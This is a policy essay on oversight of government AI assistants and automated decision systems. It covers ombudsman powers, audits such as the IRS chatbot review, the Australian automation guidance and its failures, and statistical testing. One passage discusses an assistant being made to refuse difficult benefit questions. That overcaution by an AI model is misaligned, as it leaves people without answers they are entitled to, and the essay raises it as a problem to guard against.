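An ombudsman who only recommends cannot take away anyone's legal rights, so investigations can be informal, with less need for hearings, lawyers and strict rules of evidence. The service can also be free and fairly quick. The European Ombudsman's inquiries took five months on average in 2025. Officials may also be more willing to hand over an awkward file if the worst result is a critical report. Supporters of binding power can point to Robodebt, where officials misled an ombudsman who could not give orders. Weak powers therefore do not guarantee cooperation, though officials might have hidden even more from an office that could have stopped the scheme.

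Another argument for recommendations over binding orders is democratic. Ministers answer to voters for spending and an ombudsman does not, so it would be odd if she could commit the government to spending £10.5 billion. On this view, her influence should come from publicity and Parliament. But publicity works only if somebody is paying attention, as the Dutch ombudsman found. An order to correct a false statement, or to pay one person what the law already entitles her to, also takes much less power away from ministers than an order to set up a national compensation scheme.

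Mogoeng made the most forceful case for binding power. If compliance were optional, he wrote, "very few culprits, if any at all" would let remedial action have any effect. He also argued that guaranteeing the office's independence would have little point if the people it investigated could ignore it, and that most South Africans cannot afford to go to court instead. His prediction is too pessimistic for routine administration, since EU institutions accept most proposals they are free to refuse. The prediction is much more convincing when compliance would be expensive or would embarrass somebody powerful.

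Northern Ireland's old law offered a compromise for complaints against public bodies. If the commissioner found that maladministration had caused injustice, the complainant could ask a county court for damages. The court accepted the commissioner's report as evidence of the facts unless the public body proved otherwise, but decided the damages itself. This would suit people whom an AI assistant has misled about an entitlement, because they would not have to prove the fault in the system again.

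### How many bad answers a delay allows

None of these arrangements does much for the people who use an assistant during the dispute. Suppose a government assistant has 50,000 conversations a day and 1% of them, or 500, contain an error that harms the user. If the agency resisted a correction for 420 days, the length of the longer route for a Taxpayer Advocate Directive, 210,000 people would get a bad answer. About 75,000 would get one during a five-month ombudsman's inquiry, and 7,000 if an overseer could stop the errors within 14 days.

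These figures assume that nobody asks twice and that the agency does nothing on its own, so they fit a disputed answer better than a plainly wrong one. If the error rate were 0.1%, all the totals would fall by 90%, but the longer dispute would still cause 30 times as much damage as the shorter one.

An overseer must finish investigating before making a binding order, so the order may not come any faster than a recommendation. Whether the assistant keeps giving the disputed answer in the meantime matters more. The power to order a temporary stop would let the overseer act on strong early evidence before making a final decision.

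### What a suspension would cost

Switching off the whole assistant would be a crude way to do this. Each day it would prevent 500 bad answers but also 49,500 others, or 99 for every bad one. If an ordinary answer saves the user ten minutes, the stop would be justified only if the average bad answer harmed its victim more than losing 16.5 hours would. Losing a year of Pension Credit would easily be that harmful, but paying a slightly wrong fee would not.

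Many users would also look for help elsewhere. If a quarter of them phoned, call centres would get 12,500 extra calls a day, and other callers would wait longer. People who work during office hours or find phone calls difficult might give up. Others would get a wrong answer from a tired employee or misread a web page, so the stop would not prevent all the harm the assistant had been causing.

A narrower suspension looks much better. Suppose 2,000 of the daily conversations are about Pension Credit, and 400 of the 500 errors occur in them. Stopping only those answers would prevent 400 errors but also block 1,600 good answers, four for every bad one. The suspension would then break even if the average error wasted only 40 minutes of its victim's time. If a quarter of these users telephoned, there would be 500 extra calls a day. The other 100 daily errors would continue, but the overseer could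 deal with them separately.

A law could therefore let an overseer suspend answers on one topic for up to 14 days if tests show a repeated and serious error. The evidence could come from tests like those the EU AI Act provides for in some high-risk systems. During the suspension, the assistant would give users a link to the official guidance and a telephone number. The operator would have to obey at once, as under the South African rule, but could ask a court to lift the order. The overseer could extend the order with the court's permission, so the operator could not count on simply waiting two weeks and starting again.

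The overseer will sometimes be wrong. A mistaken suspension of the Pension Credit answers for the full 14 days would affect 28,000 conversations. Most of those users could find the information elsewhere or come back later, but somebody who misses a legal deadline because of a bad answer may have no second chance. This difference justifies acting before the evidence is complete, as long as the suspension is short and covers only the affected topic.

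The threat of suspension could also make the assistant less useful. Its operator might tell it to refuse any difficult question about benefits, which would reduce wrong answers but leave people like the 72-year-old widow with no answer. To discourage this, the overseer could require the operator to publish how often the assistant refuses questions on each topic, and could investigate when a refusal rate rises sharply.

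## Ombudsmen's standards for automated decisions

By the time an overseer suspends an assistant's answers, some people have already received a bad one. Ombudsmen also try to prevent harm by telling agencies how to automate decisions properly. They wrote most of this guidance for automated decision-making, in which software makes or largely determines an official decision about a person, but it is the closest thing ombudsmen have to a standard for government assistants.

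### The Australian guide

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) is a 61-page guide that the office updated with Australia's privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department. It is based on 27 principles for automation that the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, set out in 2004. A group of agencies turned these principles into the first edition in February 2007, and the Ombudsman reissued it in 2019. The March 2025 version covers machine learning as well as systems that follow fixed rules.

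Under the guide, an agency should first decide whether a task is suitable for automation. A task is unsuitable if automating it would break the law, make decisions less accurate or significantly undermine public confidence in government. The agency needs legal authority both to make the decision and to let a computer make it. Courts have not settled whether a person must make every decision that the law leaves to an official's judgement, so the guide says agencies should not automate such a decision without independent external legal advice.

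Agencies should collect as little personal information as they can and check that they may lawfully reuse data from elsewhere. From 10 December 2026, a new law will also require their privacy policies to describe the kinds of decisions that software substantially makes, if those decisions significantly affect people's rights or interests.

The guide's advice on governance is mostly about having lawyers, policy staff, technologists and front-line staff design the system together. Each rule in the software should cite the section of the law it comes from, so that someone who cannot read code can compare the two. The agency remains responsible for all of this even if it hires a supplier.

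After the launch, staff should retest the system whenever they modify it, using cases where they already know the right outcome, and keep a tamper-proof record of how it reached each decision. The people affected should get reasons in plain English and a way to dispute the result. Before the launch, the agency should also plan how to correct errors on a large scale, for example by suspending decisions or waiving debts for everyone affected.

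A ten-page checklist restates this advice as questions for project staff. No item is mandatory, so an agency can skip inconvenient ones without telling anyone.

### Discretion, reasons and human review

The New South Wales Ombudsman has applied similar principles to a real system. *The new machinery of government* (2021) followed complaints that the state's revenue office had taken money from the bank accounts of people with unpaid fines. Lawyers advising the Ombudsman concluded that the fully automated version of the process was unlawful, because the law gave the decision to an official and no official had made it. The office then surveyed state agencies and councils to find out how common such systems were. The 2024 survey, which was voluntary, recorded 275 systems in use or planned.

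In March 2024 the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission about three AI tools it was still developing or buying. One would summarise public comments on proposed laws, another would help staff analyse competition cases, and a third would help them research and draft replies to complaints that national authorities had broken EU law. In her *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission decides*, she raised a stricter limit on discretion than the Australian one. EU institutions can delegate clearly defined technical tasks to other bodies but not policy choices, and she asked the Commission to consider how far that limit applies to AI.

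The offices also differ on what people should be told. The Australian guide focuses on the reasons for a particular decision, which staff can draw from the system's record. *Getting Ahead of the Curve* (2021), by oversight offices in British Columbia and Yukon, recommended telling people that an automated system had made a decision about them and explaining how the system works. The European Ombudsman suggested that the Commission might need to tell complainants whether AI had been used for the research, the drafting or both. The Canadian offices also wanted agencies to submit a fairness and privacy assessment of each AI system to an overseer, whereas an Australian agency does not have to share its completed checklist.

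The European Ombudsman was more sceptical of human review than her Australian counterpart. The Commission had assured her that staff would remain in control of the replies, but she pointed out that they could not repeat all of the AI's reasoning without losing the time it was supposed to save. She therefore wanted the Commission to train staff to find errors and to encourage them to depart from the AI's suggestions. The Australian guide also calls for training and says the system should remind officials that the final decision is theirs, though a reminder is little use to officials who have too many drafts to check each one carefully.

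### What 23 agencies disclosed

The effect of guidance on agencies is hard to measure, because a bad system that an agency decided not to build leaves little trace. Disclosure is easier to check. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four (17%) disclosed that they automated decisions in the information they must publish under freedom of information law, and those four were unclear about how they used automation. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, ten did not mention it, and none of the 23 had published a policy on it.

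The 17% is not a compliance rate, because an agency may have the authority to automate decisions and never use it. The reviewers found outside evidence of undisclosed automation at two more agencies, so four of the six agencies that were automating decisions, or probably were, had disclosed it. The reviewers could not tell whether the other 17 did, and they did not ask because they were testing what an ordinary member of the public could find out. They concluded that the public could find out very little, even though the OAIC considers publication a legal duty and had helped write the guide seven months earlier.

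### A change from "must" to "may"

A failure in Australia's benefits system is better evidence of how agencies treat such principles. Many Australian job seekers must apply for jobs and attend appointments to receive benefits. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised those who repeatedly fail to do so without good reason. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, while Services Australia pays the benefits and applies the most serious penalties. The harshest, cancellation, costs a person four weeks of income and requires them to reapply.

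Until April 2022, the law required Services Australia to impose the penalty if a persistent offender had no reasonable excuse for the latest failure. Parliament then changed the law's "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even when there was no excuse. For example, somebody who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day might not deserve to lose a month's income.

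The computer system stayed the same. It cancelled a job seeker's payment as soon as an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse, without anyone considering whether to cancel it. This happened 985 times to 964 people before DEWR stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46% of the 964 were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of those using the employment service.

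The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation on his own initiative and published the first results in August 2025. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) attributes the failure largely to assumptions. DEWR's policy staff thought the amendment merely brought the law into line with existing practice. They assumed the department's lawyers knew about the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the amendment. Services Australia noticed the change and wrote that it was "critically important" to discuss it. The two agencies met four days later, DEWR repeated that no process would change, and the investigators found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

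DEWR tested the software against the department's rules, so the tests could not show that those rules no longer matched the law. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations almost ten months after the first warning. It did not tell the Ombudsman until November 2024. He concluded that DEWR should have acted soon after the March draft, and that by waiting it had passed the risk to job seekers.

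The agencies broke a principle that was established by 2004, when the Administrative Review Council advised that computers should generally make only decisions that involve no discretion. The checklist might not have helped even if staff had used it, because it is meant for people who are building or updating a system, and these officials believed they had nothing to update. A rule requiring a new check of the software whenever the law changes, even if no one plans to alter the software, would have been better suited to this failure.

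### After the investigation

Anderson made seven recommendations. He recommended that DEWR not resume the cancellations until it was satisfied they would be lawful, and that it issue the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for automated employment services that Parliament had required in 2022 without setting a deadline. The other five covered the roles of staff when laws change, annual legal training, continuing checks on the system, a plan for correcting large errors, and faster action when an error is found, including telling the Ombudsman. The agencies accepted all the recommendations addressed to them.

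By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. That month the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the compensation process unfair. People who wanted to claim for further losses had to track down old records, even though the government had made the mistake. The Ombudsman recommended that DEWR also consider non-financial harm and help people provide evidence before deciding what to pay them. DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

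The safeguards have taken longer. DEWR's *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines* invited comments on a draft between 31 August and 28 September 2026. The department wants the framework to start in 2027, five years after Parliament required it.

The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 DEWR resumed cancelling the payments of people who do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks, and suspending payments to people who refuse suitable work. These penalties rest on different legal powers from the one Anderson examined in August 2025, so restarting them did not breach his first recommendation, but automated penalties were running again before the new safeguards were in force. The Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without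 trial” is back* (2026) says that DEWR plans to have the whole scheme operating by early 2027.

The government has also invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). DEWR reviewed the first 964 people's cases itself, but this larger group apparently has to apply, and some of those who lost the most may never do so.

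Guidance seems to have had little effect here, and even an act of Parliament did not produce the framework on its own. The investigation probably had more effect, since the draft framework followed Anderson's recommendation and his second report exposed the faults in the compensation process. But DEWR had already stopped the unlawful cancellations because of the outside lawyers' advice, before Anderson knew about them.

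### Applying the checklist to a conversational assistant

The Australian guide covers systems that give individuals "preliminary assessments" as well as those that make decisions. The answer the widow got about Pension Credit was close to a preliminary assessment. An agency could argue, as in *Bradley*, that it gave only general information. The guide does not settle that argument, but many of its items would be useful whether or not the agency was right.

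| Item in the guide | Does it carry over? | What it would mean for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Collect little personal information | Yes | Remove details that users do not need to share |
| Record every change to the system | Yes | Log which model, instructions and source pages were in use, and when |
| Have a fallback if part of the system fails | Yes | Stop answers on one topic and give a telephone number |
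| Test cases with known outcomes | Yes, with more tests | Ask the same question many times and in different words |
| Link each rule to the law | Partly | Link answers to official guidance, though the model has no list of rules to inspect |
| Record the path to each decision | Partly | Keep the question, answer and sources, which may not explain the answer |
| Find and compensate people after an error | Partly | Possible only if the agency can identify the users |
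| Give a statement of reasons | No | There is no decision to explain |
| Offer a review of the decision | No | A user can complain about an answer but has nothing to appeal against |

Of the items that carry over, testing needs the biggest adjustment. A system with fixed rules gives the same result each time, so one test per case can be enough. Suppose an assistant usually mentions that living alone can raise the Pension Credit threshold but leaves this out of one answer in 20. A single test would miss the fault 95% of the time, and testers would have to ask the same question 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing it.

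The checklist has no item for a true answer that leaves out something important, or for an assistant that refuses to answer. The closest the guide comes is a warning that narrowly worded questions can lead to a decision without all the relevant facts. For the widow, this would mean the assistant should ask whether she lives alone and receives a disability benefit before it quotes a threshold. Asking these questions conflicts with collecting as little personal information as possible. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that self-assessment tools may not need to store what people enter. Not storing it would ease the conflict but, as with America.gov, would leave less evidence of a wrong answer.

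A version for assistants should also include the check that was missing in 2022. Pension Credit rates normally change every April. Whenever the rates or rules change, staff should ask the assistant the affected questions again that day, even if nobody has changed its instructions.

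## Auditing a government assistant: access, tests and technical staff

An agency that retests its own assistant after every rule change is still checking its own work. An outside auditor can check it independently, but needs access to the system's files, a way to test its behaviour and enough technical skill to question the results. Inspectors general and public auditors have audited other government software for decades, and in 2026 several began auditing chat tools and AI.

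### What the operator should hand over

An auditor can learn a good deal by asking an assistant questions, but the answers rarely show why an answer is wrong. Suppose the assistant keeps leaving out the exceptions to the Pension Credit threshold. If the official guidance leaves them out too, the agency needs to rewrite the guidance. If the guidance includes them but the assistant's search missed the page, engineers need to fix the search. If the search found the page, the cause is probably the model or an instruction to keep answers short. To tell these faults apart, the auditor needs the material in the table.

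| Item | What it should include | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Every version of the system prompt, with dates and the name of whoever approved it | Whether somebody told the assistant to leave things out |
| Source documents | The pages the assistant could search on each date | Whether the guidance itself was wrong or incomplete |
| Logs | Questions, retrieved pages, answers and model version, without personal details | What users actually received |
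| Test results | The questions, the marking rules and every result, including failures | Whether the agency knew about a fault before release |
| Supplier contract | Rights to test the system and see data, notice of model changes, secrecy terms | Whether anyone can verify the supplier's claims |

Auditors also need a copy of the assistant that they can question thousands of times without the operator changing it halfway through.

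The law could require agencies to keep such a file. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for AI that US agencies use. It would record the system's purpose, where its data came from, how well it performs for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail, how the agency monitors it, and how far anyone can trace the reasons for an output. It would also contain a log of changes, the names of the responsible officials and the supplier's contract terms. If a supplier claimed trade secrecy, the agency would have to say what was missing from the dossier and why.

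An agency would need a dossier only for AI that it relies on to make rules or decide cases, so the proposal has a gap where an assistant just gives information and might not need one. Caputo would also concentrate central review on systems such as those that refuse welfare claims, and treats a website chatbot as a different kind of risk. That is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, but what the assistant told the widow led her not to make a claim, so there was no refusal to review.

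### Taking the supplier's word

A file is also of little use if nobody checks it. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province chose suppliers of AI scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into medical notes. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers, all of which had declared that they had the necessary paperwork. Eleven had not submitted an outside security audit or certificate, and five had not submitted assessments of security threats and privacy. Supply Ontario also accepted the suppliers' word that they kept patients' data in Canada.

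Supply Ontario tested the scribes on two simulated consultations. All 20 approved systems made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine made things up, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the tests. But accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario. A supplier could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

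The suppliers ran these tests themselves and submitted the notes with a signed statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario pointed out that a supplier could have processed the recordings several times, though she gave no example of this. With generative AI, repeated attempts can hide a fault even if nobody edits the notes. If a scribe gets the drug wrong in 60% of attempts, a supplier that makes five attempts and submits the best one will avoid the error 92% of the time. An auditor of a government assistant should therefore run the tests, or at least watch them.

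### The IRS chat audit

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), who oversees the IRS, examined two connected IRS chat services between August 2024 and September 2025. The first is a chatbot that the IRS introduced in December 2021 for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. Users reach the second, a live chat with an IRS employee, through the chatbot. TIGTA reported the results in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026).

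The IRS made live chat permanent in June 2025, after more than seven years as a pilot, without evaluating whether it worked. The agency had claimed that new live chat features saved time for taxpayers and staff, and officials had credited chatbots with reducing phone calls. The auditors found no analysis to support either claim.

The IRS's live chat records were not good enough for the auditors to rely on. They showed one employee handling 603 chats at the same time, although the system allows only three. Managers agreed that the figure was wrong. IRS technical staff thought employees might be failing to close finished chats, which the system then leaves open for four hours. In July 2025 they asked the supplier to find the cause, but by December neither the staff nor the supplier had found it. The system also made only 18 months of data available, so the auditors could not see records from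 before February 2023.

Employees are supposed to record one code for each chat to show how it ended. The records for 2023 and 2024 contained 635,684 codes but only 613,056 chats, because some employees had entered several codes for a chat and others had entered none. Managers knew the totals did not match but had not looked into it.

According to the codes, 290,181 chats (46%) were resolved. The auditors' unresolved total includes 136,838 people who left before reaching an employee. The IRS does not normally count that group, and without it the resolved share rises to 58%. Neither percentage shows how many people got their problem solved, because "resolved" includes people whom the employee sent to another part of the IRS.

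Users also had no easy way to tell the IRS whether its chat services had helped them. The IRS had not surveyed live chat users since September 2022. The chatbot asked users whether its information was helpful and thanked them for feedback that it said would help improve the service, but officials told the auditors that they did not collect or review the responses.

In March 2025 the auditors tested the chatbot itself. They followed 206 routes through its menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement, for example because a link was broken or the chatbot offered a form without explaining how to fill it in. They also typed 53 terms into the search box, and 44 of them (83%) got an inadequate response or none. The chatbot did not recognise "Debit Card", and it answered some terms with computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

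### Which of these tests would work on generative AI

The IRS chatbot gives prewritten answers, so the auditors needed to follow each route only once, but a generative assistant composes a new answer each time.

| TIGTA's method | Would it work on a generative assistant? |
|---|---|
| Follow the routes through the menus | No: users can ask anything, and the same question can get different answers |
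| Type in a term and see whether the chatbot recognises it | No: the assistant will nearly always reply fluently, so auditors must check whether the reply is right |
| Look for broken links | Partly: auditors must also check that the linked page supports the answer |
| Read transcripts | Yes, if the operator keeps them |
| Compare one set of records with another | Yes |
| Ask for users' feedback | Partly: people who got a convincing wrong answer may say they are satisfied |

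Checks on records carry over well to a generative assistant, but the methods used to test the chatbot's answers fail. An audit office could therefore produce a competent report on how the assistant is managed and still know very little about what it tells people.

### How many tests are enough

Auditors cannot test every conversation, so they have to take a sample. Suppose they pick questions at random from those users ask, and mark the assistant's answers. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* random tests produce no errors, the auditors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

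If the assistant makes no errors in 300 tests, the auditors can support a claim that its error rate is below 1%, and with no errors in 3,000 tests they can lower that limit to 0.1%. At 50,000 conversations a day, a limit of 0.1% would still allow up to 50 bad answers a day. A single error in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If the assistant is wrong as often as GOV.UK Chat, which met the government's standard about 90% of the time, the auditors should expect around 30 errors in 300 tests, and could conclude that the true rate was between 7% and 14%.

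The rule assumes that the markers notice every error. If they miss half of them, finding no errors in 300 answers supports only an upper limit of 2% on the error rate. Omissions are particularly easy to miss, because the marker must know what the answer should have contained. The questions also have to be chosen at random. TIGTA's auditors read transcripts from 40 live chat employees and found that 24 had handled several chats at once, but they had not chosen the 40 at random and rightly warned that the 60% figure could not be applied to all live chat employees. America.gov says it keeps no conversations. Auditors of such a service have to invent their own questions, which will probably be clearer than those of a worried claimant.

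Small groups need separate tests. If 2% of questions come from people in the widow's position, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. Even if all six answers are correct, the error rate for her group could be as high as 39%. The auditors would need a random sample of 15,000 to get about 300 questions like hers, so writing 300 versions of her question and reporting the result separately takes much less work. If they do this for 20 groups and the true error rate is 1% in each, they should expect about one group to show no errors by luck.

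Ontario bought a system that will use facial recognition to check people's identity before they use online services. In a 2022 report, the supplier had acknowledged that its test group of 214 people was "too small" and not diverse enough. Even if the system had made no mistakes, 214 tests could rule out only overall error rates above about 1.4%. If 11 of those people belonged to a particular minority, the tests could rule out only error rates above 24% for that minority. A 2023 test of whether the system could detect fake faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70, so it would have excluded the 72-year-old widow. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the ministry had not challenged these gaps in the testing.

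### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the version the auditors tested. GOV.UK Chat has already moved from one company's model to another's, and a good result on the old model would be weak evidence about the new one. A change to the instructions or the search can matter just as much.

Repeating a full audit after every small change would be impractical. Caputo suggests requiring an agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects only when a change is "material". Whether a change is material would depend on how much it affected outcomes, the factors behind them, particular groups of people or the system's basic design. The agency would set some of the thresholds in advance.

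The operator could ask the assistant a fixed set of questions before and after each change and send the auditor both sets of answers. The set has to be large. If a change doubled the error rate from 1% to 2%, expected errors in 300 questions would rise from three to six, which could easily be chance. In 3,000 questions they would rise from 30 to 60, which would almost certainly not be chance. The auditor should also keep some questions secret, or the operator may improve little besides the assistant's answers to the test questions.

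### Following up

The IRS agreed to all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and said it had already acted on four, including proper performance reviews for live chat employees. Several of its other promises were modest. When asked to check that its chat data were accurate, it agreed to identify options and then make recommendations, a reply that would count as a success in an acceptance rate.

The auditors told the IRS about the chatbot's faults in June 2025, a year before they published their findings. The IRS responded that it had repaired the links and the inadequate answers, and had asked the supplier to add a Spanish search box. In late June 2026, TIGTA (2026) still listed the recommendation as open. That may only mean that the listing was out of date or that the Spanish search box was not ready, but by then Spanish-speaking taxpayers had waited more than a year since the auditors raised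 the problem.

Auditors can warn an agency before they finish a review. On 14 October 2025, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs began reviewing the generative AI chat tools that the department's doctors and nurses, not the public, use for patient care and notes. Three months later, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of a possible risk to patients. It said the department had no process for getting feedback on the tools and detecting patterns of error, according to MeriTalk's *VHA's AI Use Poses Potential Patient Safety Risk, OIG Says*. The final report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), came out in June.

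The early warning made no formal recommendations but had some effect. Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Report Highlights Governance Issues With AI Chat Tools* says the department then arranged for staff to report AI-related problems through an existing patient safety system. The final report criticized the department's leaders, who, according to FedScoop, had put quick access to the tools ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical".

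Ontario's auditor general will follow up after two years. That is reasonable for a purchasing policy but much too long for an assistant, whose operator may replace the model several times in between. An auditor could instead retest the assistant on the questions it failed, within a month of the agency saying it has fixed the faults. The auditor should add new questions about the same faults, in case the operator corrected only the answers to the questions in the report.

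### Who has the skills

Most auditors have little experience of this kind of testing. In March 2026 EUROSAI, the association of Europe's public auditors, published *Parallel Audit on AI*, which brought together work by 12 national audit bodies, including those of France, Italy, Poland and Israel. The 12 bodies used 92 shared questions on topics such as strategy, budgets, data and staff to assess how well prepared their governments were for AI. They did not test individual AI systems.

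The answers suggest that governments do not measure their AI very well themselves. Five of the nine respondents who answered had no mechanism for evaluating the results of AI projects, yet seven of nine reported that AI had raised productivity. If the same nine answered both questions, at least three reported gains without a mechanism to evaluate them. Of six respondents, five measured productivity or use of resources, but only two used accuracy or similar measures of a model's performance.

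Auditors may struggle to find out which systems exist. Estonia's audit office, in a 2025 report that EUROSAI reprinted, found that the government's list of more than 130 AI projects was two to three years out of date. Experts doubted that many of the projects were AI. The office surveyed public bodies and found fewer than 30 systems in active use. Ten public bodies had adopted the most widely used one, Bürokratt, a chatbot that had cost more than €6 million.

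Figures on technical staff in ombudsman and advocate offices are scarce. The European Ombudsman has about 75 staff and a budget of €15.5 million, and recruited one dedicated AI officer in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*. The same staff dealt with a sharp rise in complaints that year, partly because people were using AI to find the office and write to it. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the office also had three open inquiries into AI in the EU administration. Marking 3,000 test answers from an assistant, at five minutes each, would take one person about seven weeks. The National Taxpayer Advocate's main requests to Congress for more capacity concern lawyers, control of staff and access to files, so it is hard to tell how well her office could test an assistant.

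Agencies have similar problems. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials about how their agencies supervise digital projects. The officials said that specialists in areas such as data protection were involved when a project started or changed, but generally not after they approved it. Few staff outside the digital teams had the skills to help, and some project teams narrowed their plans before showing them to the specialists. The six officials came from one training course and cannot represent German government, but their account is consistent with what happened at the IRS, where nobody evaluated live chat before it became permanent.

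### Sharing, borrowing or buying expertise

An ombudsman could hire more engineers. Three would cost the European Ombudsman about €620,000 a year, or 4% of its budget, if each cost as much as its average employee, including overheads. But a small office would struggle to keep them busy between investigations. It would also compete with private employers for them, since all nine countries that answered EUROSAI's question reported a shortage of AI experts in industry.

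A technical unit that served several offices would have steadier work and could reuse its tests. Caputo suggests giving more technical staff to the Government Accountability Office, inspectors general and the government's AI standards centre. He would also consider a central review team in the White House budget office. That team would be a poor choice for America.gov, because the budget office is directing the assistant's expansion. A shared unit would also need secure funding of its own, as the cut to the inspectors general's council showed.

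Secondments could bring in people who have recently built such systems. The obvious candidates work for the suppliers or for the agencies that run assistants, and may want to return to those employers. Restrictions as strict as those on the National Taxpayer Advocate's work for the IRS before and after holding the post would prevent most secondments, but an office could at least keep seconded experts away from any system that they or their employer had worked on.

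Universities and private firms could run thousands of tests as outside contractors. The office would have to choose and pay them itself, since a tester who depends on the supplier for future work has a reason to be lenient. The office would also need someone who understood the results well enough to ask, for example, how many of a test's 300 questions came from people living alone.

Of these remedies, a compulsory file is the least burdensome for an oversight office, because the operator does the work. Caputo would reward agencies that kept the file and obtained independent verification by having courts presume that the technical side of their decisions was reasonable, though people could still point to specific flaws. Without independent verification, the file could become another declaration like those of the Ontario suppliers. A small ombudsman's office would probably do best with one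 or two technical staff to read the files and decide what to test, leaving most of the testing to a shared unit. It would still depend on the supplier for some answers. In five of the nine countries that replied to EUROSAI on the subject, outside companies develop the government's local-language AI models, and in three more they share the work.

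## Detecting shared errors from complaints

An office with only one or two technical staff must choose which of an assistant's answers to test, and complaints are the obvious place to start. One complaint shows that something may have gone wrong for one person, but twenty about the same answer suggest a shared error, meaning a single fault in the system that affects many people in the same way. To detect shared errors, the office must record what each complaint is about, group and count similar ones, and decide how many justify an investigation.

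### The Taxpayer Advocate's system for common problems

The National Taxpayer Advocate has a unit of about 100 people that looks for problems affecting many taxpayers, while more than 1,400 others work on individual cases. Taxpayers, accountants and IRS employees can report problems to the unit. The IRS's *Evaluating and Reviewing Systemic Issues* (2022), another part of the staff manual, calls a problem systemic if it affects several taxpayers, involves the agency's systems or procedures, affects taxpayers' rights, or adds to their burden. The IRS's *Implementation of Phoenix System* (2025) updates the procedure for Phoenix, the database the unit adopted in February 2025.

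Suppose an accountant reports that the IRS chatbot told two clients they had 60 days, instead of the correct 30, to request a hearing about a lien. A manager screens the report and sends it elsewhere if it concerns only one person's tax or an employee's conduct. If the unit keeps it, the manager gives it a short keyword title. An analyst then tries to phone the accountant within seven to ten days, checks the law, searches earlier reports and, if necessary, consults specialists.

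If someone has already reported the fault, the analyst links the new report to the first one so that the unit can count them. In the manual's example, reports from California and Oregon both concern late refunds for people with a certain type of taxpayer number. Every week a group of directors and a lawyer decides how to act on the analysts' findings, for example whether to open a project. The unit generally aims to recommend a treatment within 40 business days. A project may end in a recommendation or, if the IRS resists, a directive.

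Under the procedures, no number of reports automatically starts a project. Staff treat 100 or more similar reports, usually received within five business days, as a "bulk" submission, but this mainly changes how they reply. They research the problem once and email everyone who reported it the same explanation. The 2025 update deleted a guideline to act on the most serious problems within one or two business days, although a reviewer can still ask managers for immediate action.

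The screening might miss a chatbot's mistake. If a chatbot gave 20 shopkeepers the wrong deadline, each would probably complain about a rejected request rather than the chatbot, and each complaint would look like one person's problem. It would be right to send the complaints to caseworkers, who can help. But unless the caseworkers ask where the shopkeepers got the date and record the answer, nobody will connect the 20 cases.

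### Thousands of reports and no trend analysis

TIGTA's *The Taxpayer Advocate Service Office of Systemic Advocacy Needs to Improve Program* (2025) examined how the unit had used its previous database. Reports rose from 897 in the 2019 fiscal year to about 9,400 in 2022, then fell to 5,206 in 2023. Many came from people who could not reach the IRS and were looking for help elsewhere. The share of closed reports that concerned systemic problems fell from 56% in 2019 to 12% in 2023, so the unit had to close six times as many reports to find 31% more systemic ones.

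The unit did not analyse the reports for trends. Managers were expected to tell the head of the review group when they saw several reports on one topic, but the unit could show the auditors only one example of a manager doing this, from the thousands of reports in 2022. That year it closed 452 reports as known problems that the IRS had long-term plans to fix, and opened no project to monitor any of them. The unit said that one request for clearer instructions on checking people's income took two years.

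The auditors also found that the unit had reviewed 40 of 51 sampled reports late, though they had mostly picked slow ones. Across all 9,400 reports, 9% took more than 40 days. The review group had only three permanent analysts that year. The unit accepted all 11 recommendations, including one to analyse trends. Phoenix may make trend analysis easier, but in 2022 the manual already included an instruction to link related reports, so staff will need time to look at the totals as well as better software.

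### Why one model differs from many officials

Counting complaints matters more for an AI assistant than for human advisers because the assistant's errors are more likely to occur together. If 10,000 people ask a question and each has a 2% chance of getting a wrong answer, 200 people will get one on average, but how far the actual number tends to be from 200 depends on whether the errors are related.

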